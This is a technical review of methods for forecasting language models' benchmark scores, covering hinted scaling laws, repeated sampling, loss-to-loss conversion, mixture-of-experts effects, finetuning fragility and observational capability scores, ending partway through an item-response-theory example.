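Suppose a is 2 and b is 5. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has C = 20, so at H = 1.2 the sum is 2 × 20 + 5 × 1.2 = 46. A model without hints reaches the same sum at C = 23. If the small model scores 26% at H = 1.2, the formula predicts that a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs will score 26% without hints. In practice, the forecaster fits the formula to all the small models, then sets H to zero and C to the target model's value.

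This needs no loss and no second-stage conversion. The quantity in the middle is the score on an easier version of the same benchmark.

For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses the same tokenizer. The formula was fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, and predicted that model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid from compute to score, fitted to the same models without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Fitting that sigmoid to only the three smallest models gave a prediction that was too high, which shows how weakly the scores without hints constrain it.

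The largest error at any of nine cut-offs was 6.6 points, so the accuracy at 10²⁰ FLOPs did not depend on a lucky choice of cut-off. But the hinted forecasts used repeated training runs at each budget and the two-stage test used only one, so some of the hinted forecasts' advantage came from the extra training. Unlike Marin's loss forecast, this was also a backtest, because the largest Delphi model already existed.

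Truncation and masking need only a written solution, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also test them on released families of post-trained models, averaging the two forecasts. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across these tests and the GSM8K results for Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary sigmoid. In the most extreme case, a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32B model would score nearly 100% on AIME. The true score was about 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

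An error of 4.3 points is good, but an error of 21 is easy to beat, because predicting a score of zero would have missed by only about 12 points for Qwen2.5 on AIME and 11 for the largest Qwen3 model on Humanity's Last Exam. On long extrapolations for Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high, but averaging hid this weakness because the errors happened to cancel.

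### What makes a hint informative

Making a benchmark easier does not automatically help. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a protocol that returns the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. A model with an ordinary accuracy of p then scores

H + (1 − H) × p.

If p is zero, every model scores H. At H = 0.5, a model that is close to solving the problems and one that produces gibberish both score 50%, so the scores don't show which model is better, even though they are well above the floor.

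The researchers prove a general version of this. If a model's hinted score depends only on the hint level and its ordinary score, anyone who knows the ordinary scores can calculate the hinted ones, so any forecast made from the hinted scores could have been made from the ordinary scores alone. A useful hint must therefore lead to different scores for models that score the same without it. Half a worked solution can do this, because a better model is more likely to complete it.

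A hint can also put models in the wrong order. When the researchers applied logit mixing to Qwen2.5 models on AIME, smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. A small model tends to have smaller differences between its logits, so the teacher's logits more easily determine which token the mixture favours. At H = 1, when the teacher's top token differed from the model's, the mixture favoured the teacher's token 51% of the time for the 0.5B model and 37% for the 7B model. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the spread of the model's own mostly fixed the order and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points.

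The method's main practical limit is that it needs correct solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had leading models write them. They kept 176 of the 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The questions they dropped included those with images, those with multiple-choice answers, and those for which they could not generate a correct solution. For a task that no model can yet do, human experts would have to write the solutions.

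### Trying many times

A model that fails a problem on the first attempt may solve it once in ten thousand attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until one or two are correct, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If r answers are correct after K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. PassUntil detected success rates of around 0.001% in small models, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

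The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's success at writing code. The forecast was within 0.05% of the actual value. But the largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, and the target used less than three times its compute, so the result is weak evidence about long extrapolations. On some other tasks, success rates accelerated with model size in a way the standard curve could not fit.

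Stopping at the first correct answer also overestimates the success rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average of 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, is about 4.7%, because early lucky successes produce large estimates. Continuing until there are r successes, with r set to at least two, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

Repeated sampling works best when a program can check the answers and guessing almost never succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a success rate of 0.001% means an average of 100,000 attempts per success.

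Success in at least one of many attempts may not measure the same ability as success in a single attempt. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven very weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by their average accuracy and by whether any of 50 attempts was correct. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.05), although they agreed on AIME. Using the number of attempts as a hint level generally gave better forecasts than an ordinary sigmoid but worse ones than truncation and masking.

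### Training on the task

Finetuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task, can also lift a weak model off the floor. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it moves the point where scores start to rise towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They used this to estimate where the rise begins without finetuning:

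1. Take snapshots of one small model and finetune each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, describe the scores as a flat line that turns upwards once pretraining loss falls below some value, L*.
3. Fit a curve to how L* changes with the number of examples, D. They used L* = k × (log D)^α + c.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

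In practice, they fitted all the constants at once. They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical), using snapshots of a 3B model whose scores were close to the floor. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the loss at which snapshots of 7B and 13B models began to improve.

That tolerance can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate case study, Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering Llama 2's loss by 0.15 nats would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. In more informative tests, they left out the later snapshots to see how early the method works. It could predict the rise on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on CommonsenseQA and CoLA it needed models with about half. For GPT-4,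 OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but on problems that its small models could already sometimes solve.

The method also predicts only where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go. The case study applied it to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70B Llama 2 model solved just 0.16%. It predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require a Llama 2 model several times larger than any Meta released.

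## Whether equal loss means equal performance in another training run

A second-stage fit is useful for a new model only if that model scores what older models scored at the same loss. Developers change something in almost every new recipe, such as the data, tokenizer or optimizer, so a forecaster needs to know which changes affect the relationship between loss and score.

### Different sizes, one recipe

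In the mildest case, training runs differ only in model size or length of training. The best test of this case on benchmark scores is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens. On 12 benchmarks, snapshots with the same pretraining loss had about the same score, whichever model they came from. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but weaker, between −0.83 and −0.90, on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K.

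Snapshots come from unfinished runs, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. Their results also fell on shared curves. But none of these models did much better than guessing on MMLU, C-Eval or the two versions of GSM8K. Those four benchmarks are the hardest and most interesting to forecast, and the evidence on them from the researchers' own models comes from only three training runs.

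Scores on all four benchmarks began to rise at nearly the same loss, about 2.2. To check whether the scoring rule caused this, the researchers repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the rise remained. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but it can improve without a model learning any answers. The average score falls from 1.5 to 0.75 if a model gives each of four options a probability of 25% instead of confidently picking one at random.

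The threshold of 2.2 is a loss per token measured on one bilingual text collection with one tokenizer, so it does not apply to other models. The shared curves may be more general. Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the charts in Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, and most points again fell on one curve for each of six benchmarks. However, the 65B model early in training scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that Meta may have smoothed its charts, which would distort early points most. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they did not have snapshots of the models saved during training.

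### Converting one loss into another

Models trained on different datasets are harder to compare, because each has a pretraining loss on its own kind of text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that converts one such loss into another. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. Some of the datasets were ordinary web text and one was entirely code. The researchers then paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different data, and found that

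L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on one dataset, and L₁ is the loss of the paired model trained and tested on the other. E₀ and E₁ are the losses that would remain with unlimited model size and data. A separate first-stage fit for each dataset estimates them, leaving only K and κ to fit. The formula is called a shifted power law because L₁ − E₁ is an ordinary power law in L₀ − E₀.

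Suppose E₀ is 2.0, E₁ is 1.0, K is 0.8 and κ is 1.1. A model with a loss of 3.0 on the first dataset is paired with one that has a loss of 1.8 on the second, and a loss of 2.5 is paired with a loss of about 1.37. In the actual fits, κ was between 0.88 and 1.13, so the removable loss shrank at similar rates on all six datasets. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

The fits used models trained with at most 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested them on one 3.3-billion-parameter model per dataset, trained with about 20 times as much compute (10²¹ FLOPs), and the predictions were still good. Using such fits to convert an existing scaling law can save a developer many small training runs. With only eight models trained on a new dataset, conversion could give much better predictions than fitting a new scaling law.

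The formula also describes a single model tested on two kinds of text, one of which can be the correct answers to a benchmark. E₁ becomes the lowest loss that any model trained on the first dataset could reach on the second text. For benchmark answers, κ was often below 1, so each further reduction in pretraining loss brings a larger reduction in task loss than the last. For models trained on web text and tested on code, κ was above 1 and the returns diminished. Even with unlimited compute, such a model would remain worse at code than a model trained on code.

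K, κ and E₁ all depend on the training data, so two models trained on different data can have the same loss on general text but quite different losses on a benchmark's answers.

### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

Developers also change things other than data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested many of these changes by training a model, changing one part of the recipe and training again from scratch. They plotted general loss against task loss for snapshots from both runs. If the new snapshots fell on the old curve, the change had not affected the relationship between the two losses. They used 200 to 800 snapshots per configuration and also included public models.

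| Change | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and versions of the Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Small |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT and Mamba | Small |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay | Negligible |

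Architecture's small effect on the curve is surprising because Llama and GPT are transformers, which compare each token with the earlier ones, whereas Mamba updates a running summary as it reads. By contrast, even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, shifted the curve slightly.

General loss can be misleading when models are trained on different data. For example, two of the Mamba models had 421 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens, but one was trained on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The Pile model had a lower average loss on five collections of general text (3.41 versus 3.63) but a much higher average loss on the answers to five benchmarks (4.70 versus 3.88). More than half of the difference in benchmark loss came from MMLU, probably because FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value. A forecaster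 who used the same second-stage curve for both models would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Architecture mattered little on average but sometimes mattered on a single benchmark. A Llama model and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that dataset, but their losses on ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27. This difference of 0.46 means the Mamba model gave the tokens of the correct answers about 1.6 times as much probability. It is more than half the difference of 0.80 between the two Mamba models on the same benchmark. For models of this size trained on C4 or the Pile, the two architectures differed by only about 0.1.

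One group of public models deviated noticeably from the researchers' own models, despite sharing their architecture and training data. The public models used weight tying, in which a model uses the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest weight tying as a possible cause but did not test it.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that the study measured task loss rather than accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Its results are still compatible with the weak correlations that Schaeffer and Koyejo found between bits per byte and scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared checkpoints across a wide range of losses, where a small shift is hard to see. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that were nearly alike, so small shifts made up most of the differences between them.

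The models trained for the study were also small, at about 420 million parameters, and their training used at most about 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers now use. The benchmarks covered common sense, science and exam knowledge but not mathematical problem-solving or code.

Other researchers have nevertheless started to build on the result. In their study of hyperparameter tuning in small models, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, and it lets them choose between model designs by pretraining loss alone. The assumption is reasonable for two similar designs trained on the same data, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a general rule, and mixture-of-experts models are a likely exception.

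### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all of its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks k of E experts, the sparsity is 1 − k/E, so a model that uses 8 of 64 experts has a sparsity of 87.5%. Adding experts gives the model more parameters without more compute per token. Leading developers now commonly use this design.

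At a fixed training budget, sparser models tend to reach a lower pretraining loss. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, tested whether benchmark scores improve as much as the loss suggests. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the relation between loss and score was the same at every sparsity. On reading comprehension, sparser models scored worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect this is because a sparser model does less computation per token when it answers. In line with this, letting models reason step by step before answering helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

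The effect was stronger in mathematics. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, loss kept falling on both training and held-out text, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose. Scores on GSM8K rose up to a point and then fell, even though pretraining loss was still improving.

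Maths scores rose and then fell as pretraining loss got lower, so no S-shaped curve from loss to score can describe them. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token were better at maths. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, which raised scores, and after taking a majority vote over 128 attempts. Python coding showed a similar pattern in models trained mostly on code.

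Sparsity may be only part of the explanation. With a fixed amount of data, adding experts also reduces training tokens per parameter, and maths scores were best at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. But data cannot account for the whole effect, because activating more experts helped even when tokens per parameter stayed the same.

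Task loss looks like a safer intermediate variable here than pretraining loss. On GSM8K, task loss and accuracy got worse together, so a curve that predicts score from task loss might still work. The difficulty would then be in the first-stage fit, which would have to predict task loss from the number of active experts as well as model size and data.

The same study varied the learning rate and the starting weights while keeping sparsity fixed. This produced similar differences in maths performance at equal training loss, which seems to contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that optimizer settings have a negligible effect. The disagreement may be due to the choice of benchmarks, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test maths problems. However, changing the optimizer can affect more than maths performance. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimizer that reached nearly the same pretraining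 loss as the standard method but gave better results on downstream benchmarks.

Some evidence also suggests that sparsity does little to weaken the relation between loss and performance. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models trained on repeated data, reports that task loss loosely follows loss on held-out text in models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. But accuracy stayed near chance on every benchmark except HellaSwag, one of the tasks on which sparsity had made little difference in the earlier work too.

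### What happens after finetuning

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, so a forecaster may want to use the loss measured before finetuning to predict scores after it. This is harder than predicting scores before finetuning, because two models that make almost identical predictions can have different weights and so respond differently to the same further training.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows, in an artificial setting, that models with equal loss can perform differently. The researchers generated text from known statistical processes, so they could calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. They then trained models to fill in missing words, and kept training after the loss had levelled off close to that minimum. The extra training still improved results on classification tasks. At the same loss, larger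 models also did better than smaller ones, and models deliberately trained to transfer badly did worse than normally trained ones.

Liu and colleagues measured performance by finetuning each model or by training a simple classifier on its internal activations. They therefore showed that equal loss does not guarantee equal usefulness as a starting point for more training, not that benchmark scores differ without it. Two models that give the same probabilities to every text must get the same score on any benchmark that uses only those probabilities. But real models are far from the lowest possible loss, and their errors can be in different places even when their average loss is the same.

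Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which lower loss led to worse results. They finetuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Without finetuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. After finetuning, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, the extra training reduced the finetuned model to the level of a snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens.

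Those snapshots came from one run, so each had a different learning rate. To rule this out as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and let each finish its own learning rate schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more performance. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later this reverses.

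The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, but the 7B model had also seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1B model. The problem is therefore most relevant to small models trained for a very long time. It also depends on how strongly finetuning changes the weights, since the decline started earlier at higher learning rates.

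Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer an explanation for the fragility. At the end of pretraining, the loss is close to a minimum, so for a small change in the weights

loss after the change ≈ loss before + ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

The curvature describes how steeply the loss rises around the minimum in the direction that finetuning moves the weights. Two models can have the same pretraining loss but different curvature, because the pretraining loss measures only the height of the minimum. If the curvature is five times as high in one model, the same finetuning step raises its loss five times as much.

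To find wider valleys, the researchers used an existing method, sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the correction at that point, and applies it to the original weights. On models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, the pretraining loss was similar to or slightly worse than that of ordinary training. But after finetuning on code, when both models had learned the code equally well, the loss on general text had risen by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model.

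A method might produce less fragile models just because it trains more slowly, so Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss. Those from wider valleys in the loss landscape still forgot less, which is a counterexample to the idea that equal loss means equal performance after finetuning. However, most of the experiments measured forgetting as a rise in loss, in models with at most 150 million parameters. The benchmark evidence comes from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Using the method for the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after finetuning on maths problems, and by 40% when the researchers stored the weights with 4 bits each to save memory.

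Ordinary training choices can have similar effects:

- *Weight decay:* In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, and 2.706 with a weight decay of 1.0. After finetuning, the second model was noticeably better on reasoning tasks. The study also found that a lower pretraining loss usually goes with better results, so this is an exception to a real trend.
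- *Learning-rate schedule:* According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models whose learning rate fell only partly, or not at all, were often as good or better after finetuning, despite a higher pretraining loss.
- *Optimizer:* A newer optimizer called Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than the standard AdamW at every amount of data in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). It was as good or better after finetuning when pretraining was short, and worse when it was long.

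In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues argue that lower loss does not reliably mean better task performance, and they give this as a reason to forecast accuracy directly. They cite studies by Liu, Springer, Watts and their coauthors. These three studies support the claim mainly for finetuned or otherwise modified models. They provide little evidence against forecasting a base model's score from its loss, which is how most of the ladders work.

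Measuring the loss after post-training does not solve the problem either. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a curve from parameter count to bits per byte in four families of post-trained models, leaving out the largest model in each. The points were much less regular than for Delphi, and in three of the four families the fitted E was zero, a sign that the data could not determine it. They concluded that two-stage forecasts were not feasible for these families. Post-training may not be the only cause, because each family had only five or six models and their developers may have trained different sizes on different data.

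The same researchers also chose two sets of seven weak post-trained models from several developers, one set for AIME and one for Humanity's Last Exam. They ranked the models in each set by loss on written-out solutions and by accuracy. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They had deliberately chosen models whose accuracies were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other in each set, so the result is weak evidence about larger differences, but it does show that loss cannot rank models from different families when their accuracies are this close.

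### How often the relation is regular

The studies so far mostly concern a few benchmarks each. For a broader picture, Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues, who had tested their models on 46 tasks, including the 17 in their forecast. They checked each task against the formula

score = a·e^(cx) + b,

where x is the validation loss. This makes the score a straight-line function of a transformed loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. They sorted the others into tasks on which scores got worse with lower loss, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly rose.

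The test is too strict for someone who plans to fit a sigmoid. Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 25% and follows a sigmoid, with scores of 26.3%, 33.9%, 62.5% and 91.1% as the loss falls in equal steps. An exponential that rises from the floor through the two lowest scores would predict about 85% at the third step and over 400% at the fourth. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe their category of sudden rises as sigmoid-like, so a task could fall into that category even if equal loss always meant equal score. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for most of the models, and Gadre and colleagues left many tasks out for that reason.

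The 39% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how often loss determines the score, but it is more reasonable as a warning to forecasters. A sigmoid can fit all the data well and still be hard to extrapolate from its lower end, as the Delphi forecasts showed. No sigmoid can help with a task on which scores change direction or get worse as the loss falls.

The choice of validation text also changed the conclusions. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large public dataset, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, this switch reversed which dataset looked better. This makes sense because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 has a high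 loss on code, but this doesn't hurt its performance on HellaSwag.

Of the ten tasks that appear both in those results and in a separate set of about 200 model snapshots, three gave different trends. CommonsenseQA had a clean curve in the newer results but changed direction in the older ones, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the newer results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. The first two cases are mainly reasons for caution when comparing studies. With fewer answer options, random guessing scores higher and the task is easier, so a second-stage fit made for one version cannot be expected to fit the other.

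### When to refit the second stage

How much a new training recipe affects the second-stage fit depends on which loss the forecaster uses. With loss on general text, new data or a different sparsity can change the benchmark score at a given loss, so the second stage needs refitting. With task loss, part of the recipe's effect appears in the task loss, and the first-stage fit has to account for it. The curve from task loss to score can still shift if the new recipe changes how much probability the model assigns to wrong answers.

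The table applies to forecasts that use loss on general text. Where the table lists a check as recommended, the forecaster can train a few small models with the new recipe, test them on a benchmark where they score above the floor, and see whether they fall on the old curve.

| Change between the ladder and the target | Second-stage fit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model size or length of training | Usable for base models | Du and colleagues found shared curves from 300 million to 32 billion parameters |
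| Context length | Usable | Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a negligible effect on task loss |
| Learning rate, schedule or weight decay | Usable after a check, especially on maths | Negligible effect in Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but Nakamura and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered on maths |
| Tokenizer | Usable after a check, with loss in bits per byte | Small shifts in Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
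| Transformer to Mamba | Usable after a check on each benchmark | Small average effect, but a large gap on ARC-Easy in one pair |
| Sparsity of a mixture-of-experts model | Refit for maths, code and reading comprehension | Abnar and colleagues; Nakamura and colleagues |
| Pretraining data | Refit | Brandfonbrener and colleagues; Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| Text used to measure the loss | Refit | Lourie, Hu and Cho |
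| Question format or number of options | Refit | Lourie, Hu and Cho |
| Finetuning or storing weights with fewer bits | Refit on models that had the same treatment and similar pretraining | Springer and colleagues; Watts and colleagues |

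## Inferring a capability score from public benchmark results

Leading developers usually publish benchmark scores but not losses, and the available losses come from models with different tokenizers, training data and post-training. To compare models across companies, a forecaster can instead infer capability scores from the published benchmark results and use those scores as the surrogate variable.

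### From a table of scores to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues call their version an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of training new ones. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, and put them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They estimated the missing entries, fewer than 1% of the total, from the rest.

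Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a table of their scores is repetitive. If three models scored 30%, 50% and 70% on one test and 20%, 40% and 60% on another, one number per model would be enough to reproduce all six scores. Principal component analysis finds such numbers in messier data. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

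The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to maths and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

These percentages depend on which benchmarks are in the table. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the scores, so benchmarks on which models differ widely have more influence. MMLU scores ranged from 24% to 79%, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged only from 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA scores also follow a different pattern from the others. Pythia-70M scored 47.5%, ahead of the much larger Llama-2-70B at 44.9%. A table with more benchmarks like TruthfulQA would need more components, and the 97% figure does not cover abilities that none of the eight benchmarks tests.

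### From compute to capability to a new task

Within each family, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = θ × log C + ν.

The slope θ and the intercept ν belong to the family and describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability. For the first component the lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9, and the fit was looser for the second and third. A logistic curve then connects the three capabilities, S₁ to S₃, to the score on a new task:

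score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))).

All families share this second curve, so the forecaster can fit it to dozens of models at once. That helps because some of those models already do well on the task, which is also why outside models helped with Delphi.

In an invented example with a single capability S and a score floor of zero, family A has S = log₁₀C − 22 and family B has S = log₁₀C − 21.5, where C is training compute in FLOPs. Both families score 1 / (1 + e^(−(3S − 4.5))) on some task. At 10²³ FLOPs, family A's model has a capability of 1 and scores 18%, while family B's has a capability of 1.5 and scores 50%. Family A needs about three times as much compute to match that score. A single curve from compute to score, fitted to both families, would pass between the two models and be wrong about both.

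Real families differ far more than this. Phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on synthetic text, scored 43.9% on MMLU after about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training. Llama-2-7B scored 43.8% after about 70 times as much. The comparison overstates Phi-1.5's efficiency, because its total excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Phi-1.5 scored well above Llama-2-7B on HumanEval (34% compared with 13%) but well below it on HellaSwag (64% compared with 78%), so no single number could describe both models.

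To make capabilities easier to interpret, Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute needed to match a given model using Llama 2's training recipe. If the combined capability for a task rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in Llama 2's compute, matching a model that scores 0.45 above Llama-2-7B would take 10^(0.45/1.5), or about two, times Llama-2-7B's compute.

### The held-out tests

For most tests, the researchers fitted the logistic curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the other 30.

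| What they predicted | Models held out | Compared with a curve fitted to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with reported emergence: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Models above a compute cut-off | Much smaller errors |
| Success as an agent on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which require many actions in a row | The best tenth of the models, including GPT-4 | No comparison, since developers had not disclosed compute |
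| GSM8K with a plain prompt, with step-by-step reasoning, and with a majority vote over five such attempts | Models above the cut-off | Smaller errors |

On the arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models scored close to perfect, which made prediction trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the inputs. The curves still predicted where scores would rise, even though they were fitted to models that mostly did badly. On another task, converting English into phonetic symbols, the curves predicted a rise but got its shape wrong.

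The agent result is striking but is based on very little data. The researchers had only 27 instruction-tuned models, so the best tenth is at most three models per benchmark. HumanEval had a large weight in both fits, which makes sense because many agent tasks involve writing commands or code.

For the third test, they fitted one curve per prompting method and compared the curves. Step-by-step reasoning gained more from increases in capability than majority voting did. This is a good use of the method, because the developer of a new technique rarely has the resources to try it on a full series of models at increasing scales.

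The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted performance well on the emergent tasks but were somewhat off for GSM8K with a plain prompt. These results are good evidence that the team had not tuned the curves to the models it already had.

But all these tests used the larger models' actual scores on the other benchmarks, which make a model's score on a given benchmark much easier to predict than training compute does. The compute-based curve used only compute and treated all model families as equally efficient. The comparison therefore shows that capability scores are good at predicting the benchmark results of an existing model, but not that they forecast an untrained model's results better than compute does. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues added a clarification to the paper that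 their predictions start from benchmark results and not from training compute.

A real forecast would first have to extend the family's line to the planned compute, and many families have only three to five models to fit it to. Compute was also a better predictor when the target was an average. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, the compute curve predicted the average score reasonably well, though it was inaccurate for the unusually efficient Phi models.

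The method is more clearly useful to someone who has built an expensive new benchmark and wants to know how existing models would do. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 of the 47 models gave nearly the same curves as the full set, as long as they chose families with widely spread capabilities. Models picked at random gave much worse results.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, which is hard to get for models released over a long period. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, and weak models get nothing right on the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running score for AI models from the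 research organisation Epoch AI.

They borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. Here whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range.

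Suppose two models have taken two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

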